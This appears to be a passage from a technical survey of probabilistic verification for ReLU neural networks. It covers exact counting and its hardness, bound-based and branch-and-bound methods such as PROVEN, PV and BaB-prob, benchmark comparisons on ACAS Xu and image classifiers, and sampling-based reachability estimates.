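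In their main experiments, Kofnov and colleagues compared these bounds with estimates from 100 million samples, on small networks with one to three random inputs. The estimates often fell outside the bounds, at an average of 1,093 of 8,000 points in one setting with a single random input. Kofnov and colleagues explain that the bounds are extremely tight where the distribution function is flat, so even a tiny sampling error puts an estimate outside them.

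Counting such points can make sampling look worse than it is. By the DKW inequality, 100 million samples estimate the distribution function to within about 0.0002 everywhere, with 99.9% confidence. In 11 of the 12 settings, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was at least 0.009. Sampling therefore gave a narrower range overall, though only the bounds are certain to hold.

The number of linear pieces limits the method to small problems. Kofnov and colleagues cite a growth rate equal to the layer width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For the iris network this is 12⁶, or about 3 million. For an ACAS Xu network it is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, although the input region of one property usually covers far fewer pieces.

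### Characteristic functions

Pilipovsky and colleagues avoid listing the pieces. They describe each random quantity X in the network by its characteristic function, the average of e^(itX) as a function of the frequency t:

φ_X(t) = E[e^(itX)].

This function determines the distribution completely, and it exists even for Cauchy inputs.

The method updates characteristic functions layer by layer. Multiplying X by a weight w and adding a bias b changes the characteristic function from φ_X(t) to e^(itb)φ_X(wt). If X and Y are independent, the characteristic function of X + Y is φ_X(t)φ_Y(t).

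Pilipovsky and colleagues derive the ReLU step from an identity that holds for every number x:

2e^(it·max(0, x)) = 1 + e^(itx) + sgn(x)e^(itx) − sgn(x),

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. For positive x the right-hand side is 2e^(itx), and for negative x it is 2. Taking averages leaves the problem of finding the average of sgn(X)e^(itX). This equals i times the Hilbert transform of φ_X, an integral written H(φ_X)(t):

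H(φ)(t) = (1/π) ∫ φ(s)/(t − s) ds,

where the integration approaches the point s = t symmetrically from both sides. The characteristic function after the ReLU is therefore

½[1 + φ_X(t)] + (i/2)[H(φ_X)(t) − H(φ_X)(0)].

At the last layer, another Hilbert transform recovers the output's distribution function:

P(Y ≤ y) = ½ − (i/2)H(e^(−ity)φ_Y(t))(0).

Each formula is exact for a single unit, but error enters when the next layer combines several units. A preactivation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and Pilipovsky and colleagues compute its characteristic function as a product over those outputs. They do the same for the final output. The product rule requires the outputs being summed to be independent, but they state it without that condition. Hidden units that share inputs are generally dependent, even if the inputs are independent.

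In the small network with uniform inputs, the preactivations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated, because their covariance is the variance of x₁ minus the variance of x₂, which is zero. But they are not independent, because if z₁ = 2, both inputs must be 1, so z₂ must be 0.

Without the ReLUs, the output would be z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is uniform between −2 and 2. The product rule would instead give the distribution of a sum of four independent uniform inputs, which ranges from −4 to 4.

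After the ReLU, each hidden unit is 0 with probability 1/2 and has density (2 − h)/4 for h between 0 and 2. The method computes these distributions correctly at the first layer. The table compares the exact probability that y ≤ 1.5 with the probability obtained by treating the two units as independent.

| Hidden units | Exact | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Exactly one positive, y ≤ 1.5 | 0.4688 | 0.4688 |
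| Both positive, y ≤ 1.5 | 0.1406 | 0.1538 |
| Total | 0.8594 | 0.8726 |

The independence assumption makes the computed violation probability 0.127 instead of 0.141, so the network looks safer than it is. For other targets, the assumption overstates the violation probability. For example, the output never exceeds 2, but under independence it does so with probability 1/24. The method therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the violation probability.

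The error also depends on the input distribution. If the two inputs were independent Gaussians with equal variances, z₁ and z₂ would be independent, because uncorrelated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution are independent. The method would then be exact for this network, apart from numerical error. In a typical network with more hidden units than inputs, the preactivations cannot all be independent. With two inputs, for example, the first two preactivations usually determine both inputs and hence every other preactivation.

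Pilipovsky and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random networks with two Cauchy inputs, ten hidden units and one output. In the case they describe in detail, the method computed a 23.6% probability of a safe output, while the true value was 27.9%. They attribute such differences to numerical error, which is certainly part of the explanation. A ReLU outputs exactly 0 with positive probability, and their numerical method handles the resulting jump poorly. In one comparison, using ten times as many frequencies cut the average error from 0.10 to 0.03.

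But the average error stayed between 0.021 and 0.026 as the step size of the Hilbert transform fell from 1.0 to 0.1. The independence assumption could explain this, because finer steps cannot remove the error it causes. The test is inconclusive, though, because the number of terms stayed the same, so the smaller steps also covered a narrower range of frequencies.

Plain sampling does at least as well on this example. Pilipovsky and colleagues used 10,000 samples per network as their reference for the true distribution. The DKW inequality guarantees that this many samples estimate every probability to within about 0.02 with 99.9% confidence. The characteristic-function method had a similar average error but no guarantee, and its most accurate settings took about 18 seconds per network.

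The method's main advantage is that the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of linear pieces. A network with five hidden layers of 50 units took about 15 seconds, and the computed distributions looked close to the sampled ones. Tracking the hidden units jointly would remove the independence assumption but lose this advantage, because a grid with 10,000 frequencies for each of ten hidden units would have 10⁴⁰ points.

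### Why counting is harder than searching

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is an NP problem, and counting the solutions to an NP problem is a #P (pronounced "sharp P") problem. A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and a fast program for it could be used to solve every other problem in #P quickly.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. In 2-SAT, a logic puzzle with two literals per clause, a program can quickly find a solution or show that none exists, but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

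*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. The proof uses the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks from Katz and colleagues' NP-hardness proof. Each satisfying assignment of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying assignments. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

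This proof assumes that the inputs take finitely many values, such as decimals with a fixed number of digits. With continuous inputs, an exact method has to compute volumes instead of counting inputs, and that doesn't make the problem easier.

### The volume of a single polytope

In 1988, Dyer and Frieze proved that computing the exact volume of the part of a unit cube that lies in a half-space is #P-hard if the number of dimensions can grow. This volume is the probability that a linear function of uniform random inputs is at or below a threshold, so the problem can be hard even for a network with no hidden units.

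For inputs between 0 and 1 and positive weights, there is an explicit formula:

P(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b) = (1/(n! a₁⋯aₙ)) × the sum over corners v of (−1)^|v| max(0, b − a·v)ⁿ.

Here v runs over the 2ⁿ corners of the cube, and |v| is the number of ones in v. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, the formula gives (1.5² − 0.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.875. With 50 inputs, the sum can have about 10¹⁵ terms, and their alternating signs make rounding errors a serious problem.

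Dividing the polytope into simplices doesn't avoid the difficulty. A simplex is easy to measure, but it fills only a tiny part of a high-dimensional cube. Filling a 20-dimensional cube takes at least 33 billion simplices. This is another reason the method of Kofnov and colleagues suits only networks with a few random inputs.

When the inputs are Gaussian, the probability of a single half-space is easy to compute, because a weighted sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. But a linear piece of a network usually has many constraints, and no general formula exists for the Gaussian probability of such a polytope. Botev (2016) estimates these probabilities by simulation in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, using a sampling distribution that remains accurate when the probability is very small. A ProbStar calculation can therefore list all the pieces exactly but still need numerical estimates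 of their probabilities.

### Running times in practice

Marzari and colleagues also built an exact counter that works with any complete deterministic verifier. For each box of inputs, it uses the verifier to check whether the box contains a violation and whether it contains an acceptable input. If only one kind is present, the counter classifies the whole box as that kind. Otherwise, it halves the box and repeats both checks on each half.

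The counter took more than three hours on each network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Boxes fit slanted boundaries poorly, so the counter has to keep splitting them along the whole boundary between acceptable and violating inputs. With five inputs, halving the side length of the boxes can multiply the number of undecided boxes by 16.

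Some of this computation comes from using boxes rather than from the problem's worst-case difficulty. The counter did not finish on any of the five ACAS Xu networks that Marzari and colleagues list for property 2, whereas StarV, which follows the linear pieces, took at most two hours per query on ACAS Xu with 16 processor cores.

For larger problems, Marzari and colleagues propose CountingProVe, which repeatedly splits the input region so that about half of a sample of violations lies on each side, and keeps one side at random until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count. After s splits, it multiplies the number of violations found by 2^(s−β), where β > 0 is a safety margin. On average, the result is the true number times 2^(−β), however uneven the splits were. By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the true number with probability at most 2^(−β). The method keeps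 the smallest result from r runs, which is a lower bound with confidence 1 − 2^(−βr). Applying the same procedure to acceptable inputs gives an upper bound on violations.

With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, each bound holds with just over 99% confidence. On one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe placed the share of violating inputs between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Plain sampling can give an interval of the same width at 99% confidence with about 12,900 runs of the network, which should take less than a second.

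## Proving lower and upper bounds on the probability

Exact enumeration fails when a network has too many linear pieces to visit one by one. A verifier can instead handle many pieces at once and compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability. It can stop as soon as the bounds show whether the network meets the requirement. For example, if the satisfaction probability must be at least 0.95, bounds of 0.96 and 1 prove that the network meets the requirement.

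### A single pass of linear bounds

The cheapest of these methods is PROVEN, which Weng, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs linear bound propagation once, which gives two linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the input region. Suppose an output is acceptable if it is at most t. Every input with U(x) ≤ t is then acceptable, and every input with L(x) > t is a violation, so

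P(U(X) ≤ t) ≤ P(f(X) ≤ t) ≤ P(L(X) ≤ t).

For the small network, the upper lines give U(x) = x₁ + 2, and lower lines of slope 1 give L(x) = 2x₁. With t = 1.5, U is at most t when x₁ ≤ −0.5, which covers a quarter of the square. L is at most t when x₁ ≤ 0.75, which covers seven eighths of it. The satisfaction probability therefore lies in [0.25, 0.875]. The true value is 0.859, which is close to the upper bound but far from the lower one.

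In deterministic verification, lower lines with slope 0 gave the exact minimum of the output, y ≥ 0. But that bound never exceeds 1.5, so here it identifies no violations and leaves the upper bound on the probability at 1.

For Gaussian inputs, both outer probabilities have a simple formula. If U(x) = a·x + c and the inputs are independent with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, then U(X) is also Gaussian, and

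P(U(X) ≤ t) = Φ((t − a·μ − c)/√(a₁²σ₁² + … + aₙ²σₙ²)),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Linear bounds hold only on a bounded region, so if X leaves that region with probability δ, the method must subtract δ from the lower bound and add it to the upper one.

This calculation can help a lot when there are many inputs. Suppose U is the sum of 784 independent noise values, one per pixel of a small image, each with standard deviation σ. Over a box that extends 3σ each way, the sum can reach 2,352σ, and a deterministic proof must allow for that value. But the sum's standard deviation is only 28σ, so it almost never exceeds 100σ. The gain is partial because the preactivation limits that determine the lines still come from the worst case.

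Boetius and colleagues group PROVEN with methods whose results hold only with some confidence, while *BaB-prob* classes it as sound but incomplete. The second description fits the calculation above, which uses no samples. PROVEN is incomplete because it cannot tighten its bounds if they are inconclusive.

### Confidence ellipsoids

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, also in 2019, started from an ellipsoid that contains the random input with a known probability. Their method computes a region guaranteed to contain the network's output for every input in the ellipsoid. If that region lies inside the target set, the ellipsoid's probability is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

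The method replaces each ReLU, h = ReLU(z), by three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz.

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. A semidefinite program then searches for a combination of the equation and inequalities that proves a bound on the output. This kind of program optimizes over matrices while requiring that certain quadratic expressions are never negative.

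The small network is simple enough to find such a proof by hand. From h² = hz it follows that z² − h² = (z − h)², which is never negative, so h² ≤ z² for each hidden unit. Also, (h₁ + h₂)² ≤ 2(h₁² + h₂²), because the difference is (h₁ − h₂)². Putting these together,

y² = (h₁ + h₂)² ≤ 2(z₁² + z₂²) = 4(x₁² + x₂²).

The output is therefore at most twice the input's distance from the origin. This bound is the best possible on any disc of radius r around the origin, since the input (r, 0) gives y = 2r.

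Suppose both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and are no longer restricted to the square. Every input within 0.75 of the origin satisfies y ≤ 1.5, and an input falls in that disc with probability 0.675. This is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, which is actually 0.921. The whole gap arises because the method counts every input outside the disc as a possible violation, including those far to the left, where the output is 0. If the user knows only the means and variances, Markov's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.11 on the disc's probability.

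The time and memory needed to solve semidefinite programs also grow quickly with problem size. *BaB-prob* tested the method on random toy networks with 5 or 16 inputs, and the method proved none of the 49 properties that held. On ACAS Xu it reached the 120-second limit every time, and on image classifiers it ran out of memory.

### Splitting the input into boxes

Splitting the problem can tighten single-pass bounds, as in deterministic branch and bound. Unlike a deterministic verifier, which stops at the first violation, a probabilistic one has to measure the probability of a violation.

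Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the conference version of the paper cited so far, call their algorithm PV, for probabilistic verification. It keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability, as many as the hardware can process at once.
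2. Bound the network's output on each of them with CROWN.
3. If every input in a box is acceptable, add the box's probability to the lower bound, which starts at 0. If every input is a violation, subtract its probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input and return both halves to the list.

Simple interval bounds are enough to illustrate the process on the small network. Over the whole square, they put y between 0 and 4, which doesn't show whether the outputs are acceptable. Halving both axes gives four boxes. In the two on the left, y is at most 1, so every output is acceptable. In the two on the right, the bounds are 0 and 3, so those boxes remain undecided. The left boxes hold half the probability, so the satisfaction probability is in [0.5, 1].

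Halving the undecided boxes along both axes gives eight smaller boxes. The four with x₁ between 0 and 0.5 have an upper limit of exactly 1.5, so they are acceptable too, and the interval becomes [0.75, 1].

A third round of interval bounds decides none of the 16 remaining boxes, which have sides of 0.25, because the computed range of y contains 1.5 in every one. On the same boxes, linear bounds give the exact formula, such as y = 2x₁, wherever both preactivations keep their sign. They prove four more boxes acceptable and show that another eight violate the target everywhere except possibly on the line x₁ = 0.75, which has probability zero. Counting these eight as violations narrows the probability interval to [0.8125, 0.875].

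Boxes are convenient because their probabilities are easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its interval. Boetius and colleagues also cover mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through conditional probabilities. If an input has no upper limit, PV cuts its range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining unbounded part has too little probability to matter.

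Some requirements involve several probabilities. PV runs the loop on each in parallel and combines the bounds with interval arithmetic after every round. For example, suppose a lending network must approve disadvantaged applicants at least 0.8 times as often as advantaged ones, and each group makes up half of the applicants. If the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged and approved is between 0.20 and 0.22, and the probability that an applicant is advantaged and approved is between 0.24 and 0.26, the ratio could be from 0.77 to 0.92. Once the loops have narrowed these ranges to [0.208, 0.212] and [0.248, 0.252], the ratio is at least 0.825, which proves the requirement.

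### When PV is certain to finish

PV is sound as long as its bounds on the network's output are valid. Valid bounds ensure that it never puts a box in the wrong category, and the boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added.

Completeness needs more. Besides the two assumptions described earlier, about the threshold and the edge of the target set, the proof by Boetius and colleagues puts a condition on each part of the loop:

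- The bounds on the output must close in on the true value as a box shrinks to a point.
- The splitting rule must eventually shorten every side of a box.
- The selection rule must eventually reach every undecided box that has positive probability.

The first condition is not obvious for CROWN, because a smaller box can produce a worse bound. For a single ReLU with a preactivation between −3 and 2, CROWN's usual rule uses a lower line of slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. If the preactivation is between −1 and 2, the rule uses slope 1, and the lower bound drops to −1. Boetius and colleagues address this problem by showing that CROWN's bounds always lie within those of a cruder interval method, whose bounds shrink steadily with the box.

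Choosing the most probable boxes satisfies the third condition, because splitting produces less probable boxes, so every box is eventually chosen. Always cutting the longest side satisfies the second. The version of PV in the experiments instead tries a cut along each input, estimates the new bounds with interval arithmetic and keeps the most promising cut. This rule might never cut along some input, so the completeness theorem does not apply to it. Boetius and colleagues report that cutting the longest side at every k-th split restores the guarantee while slowing PV down only a little.

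### How fast PV is

FairSquare, a verifier from 2017, also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it uses a logic solver to find each new box, which is much slower than bounding the output. Its benchmark has 18 fairness problems on networks with two or three inputs and at most two hidden units. PV solved all 18 in under a minute each. FairSquare solved 14 within 15 minutes, taking a median of 44 seconds, while PV took a median of 4 seconds on the same problems.

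These fairness results depend heavily on the input distribution. The original benchmark gives positive probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, three of the properties that PV had proved no longer held, and PV could not decide a fourth within 15 minutes.

SpaceScanner, published by Converse, Filieri and colleagues in 2020, divides the input space into polytopes instead of boxes. Its main test takes 25 inputs of one ACAS Xu network, varies two of the five input values by up to 5% of their range, and bounds the probability of each of the five advisories. SpaceScanner's reported mean time was 33 minutes per problem. PV took a mean of 21 seconds, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209, on weaker hardware (a four-core desktop processor from 2013). The comparison is approximate because the two tests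 did not use the same 25 inputs, and with only two random inputs the problem is easy to solve by splitting into boxes.

Letting all five inputs vary is harder. The next table shows PV's bounds on the probability of violating property 2 under uniform inputs. The exact values come from ProVe_SLR, a faster version of the exact counter by Marzari and colleagues that runs on a graphics processor.

| ACAS Xu network | PV after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
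|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The bounds tighten quickly at first and then slowly. With five inputs, halving the width of the interval means halving the sides of the undecided boxes, which takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes, as with the exact counter. Networks 4-3 and 5-8 roughly follow this rule. Between one minute and one hour, the width fell by a factor of about 2.6, which by this rule takes about 2.6⁴ ≈ 46 times as many boxes, and the time grew by a factor of 60.

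Proving bounds on the probability takes more computation than estimating it by sampling. On network 4-3, about 16,000 random samples would give a 99.9% confidence interval as narrow as the bounds PV proves in an hour.

PV's running time depends more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. PV checked the fairness requirement in less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values. With four variables, the running time barely differed between networks of 10 and 10,000 hidden units. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the larger networks' boundaries were no more complicated than those of the small ones, because four variables give a large network little extra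 to learn.

### Splitting on preactivations

In deterministic verification, splitting on the signs of preactivations works better than splitting the input space when there are many inputs. Boetius and colleagues consider this promising for probabilistic verification too, but note that the resulting regions are no longer boxes, so their probabilities require heavy computation. BaB-prob splits on preactivation signs and estimates those probabilities by sampling.

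BaB-prob begins with the same linear bounds as PROVEN. It then splits on the sign of an undecided preactivation z, as in deterministic branch and bound, and computes new linear bounds for each branch. It uses these to bound the probability that an input belongs to the branch and is acceptable, then sums the bounds over all branches. At each step, it splits the branch with the widest gap between its lower and upper probability bounds.

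The small network needs three splits, again with lower lines of slope 1:

| Step | Branches | Bounds on the satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any split | 1 | 0.25 to 0.875 |
| Split on z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.625 to 0.867 |
| Split the branch z₁ ≥ 0 on z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 3 | 0.8125 to 0.859 |
| Split the branch z₁ < 0 on z₂ | 4 | exactly 0.859375 |

After the first split, the branch with z₁ < 0 is acceptable wherever z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 1.5, that is, z₂ ≤ 1. This part has probability 0.4375, and the other branch contributes at least 0.1875, so the lower bound is 0.625. After three splits, the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed on each branch, and the four branches are the four triangles of the exact calculation.

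In this network, the condition z₁ ≥ 0 is a linear inequality in the inputs. In later layers, z is not linear in x, so BaB-prob can only bound it above and below with linear functions. For some inputs, the lower function is negative and the upper one is positive, so these bounds do not determine which branch the inputs belong to. The algorithm leaves these inputs out of both lower bounds on the probability and may count them in both upper bounds. *BaB-prob* calls their probability the uncertainty level of the preactivation.

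This leads to two strategies. BaB-prob-ordered splits all undecided units in one layer before moving to the next, starting with the first, which keeps the uncertainty level at zero. BaB+BaBSR-prob uses a score from deterministic verification to rank units by how much splitting them should improve the output bounds. It then splits the highest-ranked unit whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01.

The soundness proof goes through the layers in order and shows that every input counted in a lower bound belongs to its branch and is acceptable. The completeness proof is simpler than PV's. A branch's two bounds coincide once all its signs are decided, so for a network with n hidden units, the algorithm computes the exact probability after at most 2ⁿ branches. It can therefore decide even when that probability equals the threshold, a case where PV might run forever. Both proofs assume exact branch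 probabilities, but the sampled version only estimates them.

### Which kind of split works better

*BaB-prob* compares both strategies with PV and PROVEN on problems with Gaussian noise. Each verifier has 120 seconds to decide whether the satisfaction probability is at least 0.95, and the table gives the share of problems decided. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs, and MLP-256-6 is a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 256 units.

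| Problems | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| MNIST, MLP-256-2 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, MLP-256-6 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, MLP-1024-10 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
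| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

PV is far ahead on ACAS Xu. Halving the range of one of the five inputs narrows the preactivation ranges of all 300 units, while splitting on the sign of one unit's preactivation makes only that unit exact. With 784 inputs the situation is reversed, because halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the preactivation ranges.

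On MLP-256-6, PV decided 7 of the 30 problems and took 92.01 seconds on average. The 23 problems that reached the 120-second limit account for 92 seconds of that average, so PV must have solved the other seven almost instantly and solved no more in the remaining time.

On MLP-256-2, PV did worse than PROVEN, which never splits. PV uses linear bounds only to decide whether a whole box is acceptable, and discards them if they are inconclusive. PROVEN measures the part of the region where the linear bound meets the requirement. On the small network, one pass of linear bounds likewise gives a probability interval of [0.25, 0.875] with PROVEN but leaves the undivided square undecided with PV.

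The ACAS Xu result might understate PV's speed. PV is designed to process many boxes in parallel, but it handled only eight at a time here on a powerful graphics processor, and only four on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Larger batches would probably help on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but would make little difference on MNIST, which has 784 and needs an enormous number of boxes.

Of the two BaB-prob strategies, splitting layer by layer works better on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of units in one layer, ranking the units instead reduces the number of splits by up to a factor of 100.

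### Choosing where to cut

PV always halves a box, even if the boundary between acceptable and violating inputs runs close to one side. Li and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, uses regression trees to place the cuts instead. A regression tree repeatedly splits a set of points, using one input at a time, so that the points in each final group have similar values.

The method takes the most probable undecided box, draws sample inputs from it and runs the network on them. If the sample contains both acceptable and violating inputs, the method mostly keeps those with outputs near the edge of the target set and draws more to replace the rest. It then fits a tree to the resulting samples. The tree's leaves correspond to smaller boxes, and CROWN checks each one. The samples affect only where the box is cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot make its bounds wrong.

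Li and colleagues tested this on property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs and compared it with ProbStar, the star-set method of Tran and colleagues. Both methods ignored regions with probability below 10⁻⁵. The widths below are the upper bound minus the lower bound on the satisfaction probability, in percentage points.

| ACAS Xu network | Width, regression trees | Time | Width, ProbStar | Time |
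|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 1.5 | 47 s | 6.3 | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 6.8 | 241 s | 8.8 | 430 s |
| 2-9 | 4.6 | 249 s | 12.0 | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 4.9 | 190 s | 5.6 | 274 s |
| 3-6 | 6.7 | 360 s | 10.0 | 577 s |
| 3-7 | 7.6 | 386 s | 8.6 | 465 s |
| 4-1 | 3.8 | 155 s | 8.4 | 347 s |
| 4-7 | 6.6 | 382 s | 10.1 | 436 s |
| 5-3 | 2.7 | 81 s | 4.6 | 145 s |

The regression trees gave a narrower interval than ProbStar on all nine networks. They ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar cannot use, but their intervals would be narrower on any hardware. The improvement was largest, a factor of four, on network 1-6, where Li and colleagues tuned their settings by trying 250 combinations. On the other eight networks, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.6.

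ProbStar was better at finding violations. Its upper bound was at least as tight as the regression trees' on all nine networks. For network 1-6, the regression trees gave [0.985, 1.000] and ProbStar gave [0.934, 0.997]. If both intervals are valid, the true probability lies in their overlap, [0.985, 0.997], which is narrower than either.

Li and colleagues also tested a rocket landing controller with nine inputs. On four problems, their probability intervals were 65, 27, 23 and 8 percentage points wide, compared with 72, 83, 55 and 36 for ProbStar. An interval 65 points wide has little practical use. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

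In a separate test, the rule for choosing cuts mattered much more than how the samples were drawn. The rule favours cuts that separate low outputs from high ones, with an adjustment for the lengths of the sides. Replacing it with cuts along the longest side raised the average width from about 3.4 to 6.5 points on ACAS Xu, and from 25 to 92 on the rocket controller. Changing the mix of uniform and Gaussian samples had little effect.

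### Why plain branch and bound timed out

Li and colleagues include a third method in their ACAS Xu comparison, which they describe as the basic branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues. It failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. The task was different from the one above, where PV decided 92% of ACAS Xu problems within two minutes, so the two results need not conflict.

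In the *BaB-prob* test, PV only had to determine whether a probability was at least 0.95. If the true value is 0.99, PV can stop once it has proved 0.95, with up to 5% of the probability still undecided. Li and colleagues' baseline had to continue until every undecided box had a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. By the rule for five inputs, making an interval ten times narrower takes about 10,000 times as many boxes, so requiring a narrower interval can increase the running time from seconds to hours.

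The baseline also always cuts the longest side, whereas PV is fast partly because it looks for the cut that most improves the bounds.

A method that times out in this sense can still have useful bounds. Li and colleagues report no bounds for the nine runs that timed out, but they do report bounds for timed-out runs in a second experiment, which used ACAS Xu networks with tanh units instead of ReLUs and a 30-minute limit. On network 2-2, the baseline had bounds of [0.962, 1.000] when it reached the limit. This interval is wider than the [0.982, 1.000] from the regression trees, but it is enough to prove that the probability meets a requirement of at least 0.95.

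## Estimating the output set itself from samples

Sampling can also estimate the output set when no target set is given. For example, an engineer may want to know the range of steering commands a controller can issue before deciding which limits are safe. The simplest estimate is the range from the smallest to the largest sampled output.

This sampled range always lies inside the true range, because every sampled output is reachable. In the small network, the reachable set is [0, 2] and the output's distribution function is F(y) = 1/4 + y/2 − y²/16. Substituting y = 2 − t gives

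P(y > 2 − t) = 1 − F(2 − t) = t/4 + t²/16.

All N samples stay at or below 2 − t with probability (1 − t/4 − t²/16)^N, which is about e^(−Nt/4) for small t. The largest sample is therefore on average about 4/N below 2. With 1,000 samples, a typical sampled range is [0, 1.996].

The part of the output set that the samples miss is small, but it can change the answer to whether every output stays in the target set. For example, the claim y ≤ 1.999 is false, and a random input violates it with probability 0.00025. In 78% of samples of size 1,000, no output exceeds 1.999, so the sampled range supports the false claim.

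The shortfall shrinks quickly here because the output equals 2 along a whole edge of the square. It shrinks much more slowly when the maximum occurs at only one corner of a high-dimensional box. For example, the sum of five inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, exceeds 5 − t with probability t⁵/120 for t up to 1. The largest of 1,000 such sums falls short of 5 by about 0.6 on average, and the largest of a million by about 0.15.

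### Hulls and padded hulls

When a network has several outputs, the estimate also needs a shape. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, use the convex hull of the sampled outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. They prove that this hull converges to the convex hull of the reachable set as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a bounded set, the function is continuous, and the samples have a positive chance of landing near every reachable output. ReLU networks are always continuous, so they satisfy the second assumption. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

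The hull of sampled outputs can include points the network never produces and still miss some that it does. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the two outputs x and |x| has a V-shaped reachable set. The hull of its sampled outputs includes points between the arms of the V but misses the tips of the arms.

Lew and Pavone also speed up convergence by using the gradient to move the sampled inputs so that their outputs lie further from the centre of the current hull. In the small network, the centre is close to 1, so an input in the right triangle with x₁ above about 0.5 moves towards the edge x₁ = 1, where the output is exactly 2. Inputs in that triangle with smaller x₁ move towards output 0. The moved inputs no longer follow the original distribution, so they cannot be used to estimate probabilities.

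*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) enlarges the hull of the sampled outputs by a distance ε in every direction. Suppose outputs move at most L times as far as inputs do, and every input on the boundary of the input set lies within ε/L of a sampled input. Then the output of every boundary input lies within ε of a sampled output, so the enlarged hull contains it. If the boundary of the reachable set comes entirely from boundary inputs, the enlarged hull contains the whole reachable set.

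To bound the chance that the samples leave a gap, the proof covers the input boundary with D balls of radius ε/(2L). If a random input lands within that distance of any given boundary point with probability at least Λ, then M samples leave a gap with probability at most

D(1 − Λ)^M.

For the small network, L is 2. With ε = 0.01, 1,600 discs of radius 0.0025 cover the edge of the square. For 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 22,850 inputs drawn uniformly from the edge, or 11.6 million drawn from the whole square, because few of those land near a given point on the edge. About 2,750 inputs from the whole square would actually be enough to bring the largest output within 0.01 of 2 with the same confidence, but calculating that number requires knowing the distribution of the output.

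This guarantee is stronger than those from ordinary sampling because it covers every input. Unless the sample was unlucky, no output lies outside the padded hull, however rare it is. But the conditions are demanding:

- The user needs a proven value of L, which takes a separate analysis of the network.
- The extreme outputs may come from the interior of the input set. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is largest at x = 0. Covering the whole input set instead of its boundary solves this but takes more samples.
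- The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For five inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 300 billion.

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a system with two state variables and a ReLU controller with two layers of five units. Taking L to be 1, they calculated that 1,400 boundary samples are enough for ε = 0.02 and 99.99% confidence. Their estimates were tighter than those of the deterministic tool ReachLP, even when it split the input set into 16 parts. However, the reference set came from a million samples of the same kind, so the comparison could not reveal outputs that sampling misses.

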